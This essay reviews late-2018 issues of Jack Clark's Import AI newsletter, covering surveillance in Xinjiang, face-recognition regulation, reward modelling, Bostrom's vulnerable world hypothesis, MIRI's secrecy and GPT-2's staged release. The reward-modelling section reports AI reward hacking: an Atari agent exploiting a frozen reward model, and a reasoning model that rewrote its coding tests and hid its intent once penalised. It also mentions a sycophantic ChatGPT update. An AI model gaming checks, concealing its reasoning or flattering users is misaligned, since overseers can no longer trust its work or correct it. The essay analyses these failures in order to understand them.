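Clark's point about data was stronger for surveillance. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman later found that Chinese face-recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them access to a lot of government data, so police surveillance was also helping to build China's AI industry.

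### What the newsletter left out about Xinjiang

Chinese state surveillance comes up twice in the fourteen issues, both times in passing in issue 123. In an item on AI safety, Clark cited "large-scale surveillance systems being deployed in countries like China" and self-driving cars in Arizona as examples of AI that many people would encounter. Van der Merwe reported that the Google employees' letter accused the company of complicity in Chinese surveillance and human-rights abuses. Clark also summarized the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for preventive policing in that issue, but did not mention what China was doing.

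Journalists and human-rights groups had already published a good deal about Xinjiang. In February 2018 Human Rights Watch described a police system there that combined information from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to flag people as suspicious. The police then detained some of them. In August a member of a United Nations committee cited estimates that China was holding a million Uyghurs in camps. In September Human Rights Watch published a long report on mass detention and torture in the region.

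Clark mentioned two companies linked to surveillance in China. In issue 117, he described iFlytek, whose speech-recognition service helped to transcribe the lip-reading dataset, only as "a Chinese speech recognition company". Human Rights Watch had reported a year earlier that iFlytek supplied voice-recognition systems to police in Xinjiang. In issue 125 (December 17), Clark called SenseTime a "computer vision giant" and discussed only its research on automating the design of neural networks. The US government put both companies on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over the repression in Xinjiang.

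The newsletter's format partly explains the omission, because Clark mostly summarised technical papers and these were not about Xinjiang. But the policy section carried news, and van der Merwe covered Dragonfly there twice.

### Calls for rules in the West

Both writers paid more attention to what Western governments should do about surveillance. In issue 120 van der Merwe reported a speech by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wanted limits on face recognition so that 2024 would not look like *1984*. In issue 125 he summarised a longer post in which Smith proposed laws to prevent discrimination, protect privacy and safeguard democratic freedoms. Microsoft also announced six principles for its own use of the technology, such as telling people about it and asking for their consent. Van der Merwe called the post "detailed and sensible".

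In issue 127 Clark covered the annual report of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. He counted 44 words beginning with "regula-" in its 62 pages. The institute wanted separate rules for each sector and a waiver of trade secrecy by companies, so that outsiders could examine the algorithms that public bodies use. It also warned that companies' promises to govern themselves could delay or displace binding law. Clark noted with amusement that the institute's founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, had ties to Microsoft and Google, two of the companies it criticised.

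The warning applied awkwardly to Microsoft, which was asking for laws while writing its own principles. In 2020 its home state, Washington, passed a face-recognition law that Microsoft supported and that a state senator employed by Microsoft had sponsored. The law required public agencies to test the technology and, in most cases, to get a warrant before using it for continuous surveillance. Civil-liberties groups had wanted a moratorium instead. In June 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a federal law, which still did not exist at the start of 2026.

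Other governments went further than Microsoft had asked. San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition in May 2019. The European Union has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes, terrorist threats and missing people. China's national rules, in force since June 2025, require organisations to offer people another way to prove their identity where one exists, but allow face-recognition cameras in public places for public security.

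## What did it say about AI safety and about withholding research?

AI safety, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm, was a tiny field in 2018. In issue 126 (December 24), van der Merwe put global spending on it at about $10 million a year, compared with an estimated $19 billion on AI as a whole. In issue 114 (October 1), he reported that DeepMind divided the field into specification (making a system's behaviour match its operator's intentions), robustness (keeping it safe when its surroundings change or someone attacks it) and assurance (understanding and controlling it while it runs). In issue 119 (November 5), he summarised a post by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, who asked which of the field's assumptions would hold for later systems, as road design carried over from horse-carts to cars but ways of disposing of horse dung did not.

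Clark's main item on safety research, in issue 123 (December 3), was about specification.

### Reward modelling

Reinforcement learning depends on a numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as one, but nobody knows how to write one for answering emails or running a business. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning the reward from people instead.

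A person watches what an AI agent does and gives feedback, for example by choosing the better of two attempts. A second system, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how the person would rate other behaviour. The agent then practises by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's ratings instead of a game's score. The person keeps giving feedback during training but doesn't have to judge every action, which matters because an agent could need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game.

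The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. If the second assumption is true, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. That assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues thought that also asking for an explanation would usually solve this.

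The researchers proposed using the method recursively when results are too long or too technical for anyone to judge alone. Reading every draft of a fantasy novel would take far too long, for example, so people would first train helper agents on easier jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing the prose. With their help, a person could judge the agent that writes the novel. Agents trained in this way could then help people judge even more capable ones. The researchers did not know whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow from one round to the next. They also warned that if the helpers overlooked some aspect of the work, the next agent might do anything with it.

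They described this as a form of iterated amplification, an earlier idea of Paul Christiano's. In the Alignment Forum discussion *New safety research agenda*, one reader asked whether they were proposing anything new. Oddly, Clark's item didn't mention Christiano, though the two worked together at OpenAI and Clark had recommended an interview with Christiano in issue 115.

Leike and colleagues listed five difficulties:

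- People may not be able to afford to give enough feedback.
- The reward model may misjudge situations unlike those it learned from.
- The agent may exploit mistakes in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking.
- Some outcomes are so bad that the agent must avoid them without ever trying them, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients.
- The agent may behave badly even when the reward is right, because it has not learned well enough.

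Leike and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with an Atari experiment. Researchers trained a reward model on a game, froze it so that it stopped learning, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's ratings of the agent kept rising while the agent's real score fell sharply, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. Leike and colleagues called exploitation of the reward model's errors "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Continuing to give the model feedback helps with this problem, but it would not stop an agent from tampering with the reward directly. In Super Mario World, a flaw lets a player run new code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score.

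Clark listed all five difficulties but sounded more hopeful than the researchers. He noted that there were several ways to tackle each one, which seemed to raise the chance that something would work. He left out the researchers' warning that success was not guaranteed.

Clark also wondered about getting as many people as possible to train AI systems by expressing their preferences, since many political systems rest on people expressing theirs by voting. This would require deciding whose preferences should count and how to combine them, and he didn't suggest how to do either. Leike and colleagues had deliberately set both questions aside by considering only one agent and one user.

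### What became of the method

Reward modelling became a standard way to train chatbots. In January 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a language model trained with a learned reward. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, that November. In Krakovna's terms, the method carried over well from game-playing agents to a very different kind of system.

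The recursive part has been tested less. In June 2024 OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers who used it did better than those without it 60% of the time, although it also reported some bugs that didn't exist. This is encouraging, but it involves only one layer of help, and the researchers' main worry was that errors would build up over many layers.

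Clark's hope for mass participation has partly come true, with mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In 2023 Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

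Reward hacking has turned out to be as serious as Leike and colleagues feared. It was part of the reason DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained its reasoning model R1 on reasoning tasks, and instead rewarded answers that a computer could check. But agents can cheat on such checks too, for instance by changing the tests that their code has to pass. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had cheated on coding tasks during training, and had often written out its plan to cheat first. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but hid its intentions, so punishing the visible signs of cheating may only make it harder to detect.

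Christiano described a broader version of the problem in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He feared that people would train increasingly capable systems to achieve whatever was easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes, and would gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they really wanted. Cheating on coding tasks fits the first half of this warning but is little evidence for the second.

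### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Clark's next item in issue 123 was about a much broader danger, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), and a black ball would be the civilization-destroying kind. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it.

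His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the alternative history, governments could try to ban physics research or confiscate all the glass, but someone would eventually leak or rediscover the secret, and a few people would use it. Many cities would be destroyed even if the authorities responded with informers, constant surveillance and summary executions.

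Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

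Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation |
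| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause devastation by accident |

Clark reported that Bostrom considers four remedies. Bostrom rejects two of them, restricting technological development and changing people's motives, as unlikely to make the world stable enough. The other two are effective global governance and preventive policing, which means watching citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Policing mainly addresses easy nukes. A safe first strike or a worse global warming calls for global governance, since states themselves may be the danger.

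Clark thought the AI of 2018 was unlikely to be a black ball, but he found it plausible that a later system would be. He asked, "What will we do, then?" He had often worried about governments' growing power over their citizens, but he didn't say whether he thought Bostrom's remedies were worth the risk.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to global governance in a late 2018 blog post, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. He argued that separate governments are unlikely to all make the same fatal mistake, whereas a single world government's mistake could doom everyone. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise people and create more of the attackers it is meant to stop. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument doesn't settle whether such changes are desirable, because it leaves out important considerations. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies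 make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These seem easier to defend than global surveillance, but they only work against dangers that someone has foreseen. Van der Merwe evidently found the argument important, since he and Bostrom published a popular version of it in 2021.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

Bostrom's story also shows why secrecy is difficult. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. They had little reason to listen unless he explained why, but explaining spread the dangerous idea.

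In issue 122 (November 26), Clark reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced the policy in *2018 update our new research directions*. MIRI expected to work faster if its researchers didn't have to write for outsiders or justify their intuitions to them. It also feared that its new work might help others build powerful AI sooner, before anyone knew how to make it safe. And it saw some merit in isolation, because people working alone had often done the early work in a science.

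MIRI admitted that secrecy would make it harder to hire and assess researchers, get useful feedback and raise money, and would cause social and logistical problems. Raising money was the least pressing of these, because MIRI had received millions of dollars from donors who had profited from the cryptocurrency boom.

The lack of feedback was a more serious problem. Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for an alternative that would be easier to understand and control than gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections. Its wider aim was "deconfusion", his term for finding concepts clear enough that people could think about a problem without talking nonsense. He conceded that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. Outsiders could hardly check such progress without seeing the arguments. Soares's own examples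 also count against long secrecy. Faraday had good intuitions about electromagnetism, but the field moved faster once Maxwell had put them into a form that other people could use.

Clark was sympathetic to withholding some research. Under the label "Secrecy is not so crazy", he wrote that many AI researchers were privately considering whether and when to withhold some of their work. They worried that harmless methods would be put to harmful use and, in the longer term, about powerful, unsafe systems. He pointed out that OpenAI had said in its charter, published that April, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

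At the end of 2020 MIRI said that the research it had withheld had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. In January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical work could make the switch. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The research might have failed in public too, so its failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. But secrecy had drawbacks for MIRI, and there is no sign that it kept anything dangerous from people who would have misused it.

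### Synthetic faces and video

Fake images gave Clark a more concrete reason to think about what researchers should release. Most of the image generators he covered were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing.

In issue 114, Clark reported on BigGAN, which used two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and processed eight times as many images at each training step. It could make pictures 512 pixels square, and users could trade variety for realism. From admittedly hand-picked examples, Clark concluded that a patient person with the right data could now make photorealistic fakes. In issue 119, he described a face generator that one person had built in three weeks. He judged that the work was still too hard for many people to abuse but was getting cheaper, and he praised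 the builder for discussing ethics.

Clark was less pleased with NVIDIA, whose researchers had generated images of faces realistic enough to fool most people (issue 125, December 17). Their network adjusted an image's "style" at every layer, which let users control large and small features separately. It also added random noise to produce fine detail such as strands of hair. The paper briefly discussed bias in the training pictures but not what customisable fake faces might mean for policy, an omission Clark called "a missed opportunity". NVIDIA planned to release the code and some trained networks.

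His complaint was reasonable. NVIDIA released the code in February 2019, and within days an engineer used it to build a website that showed a new fake face on every visit. That June the Associated Press reported on a LinkedIn profile that was apparently part of a spying operation, with a photo that experts thought was computer-generated. A paragraph on policy wouldn't have prevented this, but it might have made NVIDIA think about what to release and when.

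For video, Clark wanted a way to see trouble coming. In issue 124 (December 10) he welcomed Fréchet Video Distance, a measure from Google researchers. It uses a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips, which turns each video into a list of numbers. The measure then compares the lists for real videos (R) with those for generated ones (G):

d² = |μ_R − μ_G|² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

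Here μ is the average list, Σ describes how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A smaller distance means that the generated videos look and move more like real ones. In the researchers' tests, this distance matched people's judgements of quality better than other measures did.

Clark thought the measure could help people estimate when fake video would become good enough to cause trouble outside AI research, above all as automated propaganda. In the same item, he observed that progress tends to speed up once researchers agree on a measure. He didn't discuss whether this one could therefore bring the trouble sooner. A week later he wondered how long it would take to make coherent videos of any length. OpenAI showed minute-long clips from its Sora model in February 2024, a little over five years later.

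### GPT-2

Less than three months after Clark's comment about secrecy, OpenAI acted on the same concern. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in convincing English. Citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, which had less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. Clark co-wrote the announcement and defended it in the press. He told *The Guardian* that OpenAI needed to experiment to find out what the model could do, and that other people were better at imagining malicious uses.

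Anandkumar, who had led the campaign to rename NIPS and by then also directed research at NVIDIA, told Clark on Twitter that this was the opposite of open. She accused OpenAI of spreading fear, exaggerating how new its work was and making it harder for others to reproduce. OpenAI had partly answered these criticisms in its announcement, where it acknowledged that other groups could build such a model, called the decision an experiment, and said it wanted to give people time to discuss the consequences. Over the next nine months it released the larger versions one by one, and in August Clark co-wrote a report on the strategy.

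The delay didn't keep a comparable model from the public for long. That same August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger, though it doesn't show that the caution was pointless, since OpenAI couldn't have known in February how people would use the model.

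Clark came close to saying so himself in an essay five years later. Willison (2024) reported in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark compared the decision to trading on the stock market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. In another passage, quoted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark warned against betting confidently on one particular future. He added that policies built around risk tend to give regulators a lot of power, which governments are reluctant to give back. He could have made the same objection to Bostrom's remedies in 2018.

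Withholding research has since become common. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more. In *Import AI 377* (2024), Clark reported that Microsoft was not releasing VALL-E 2, a system that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

Other developers still give their models away, as DeepSeek did with R1, so a company that keeps a model's weights private may not keep the model's abilities scarce for long. In August 2025 OpenAI released two downloadable language models, its first since GPT-2. First it trained test versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even these fell short of its threshold for high risk.
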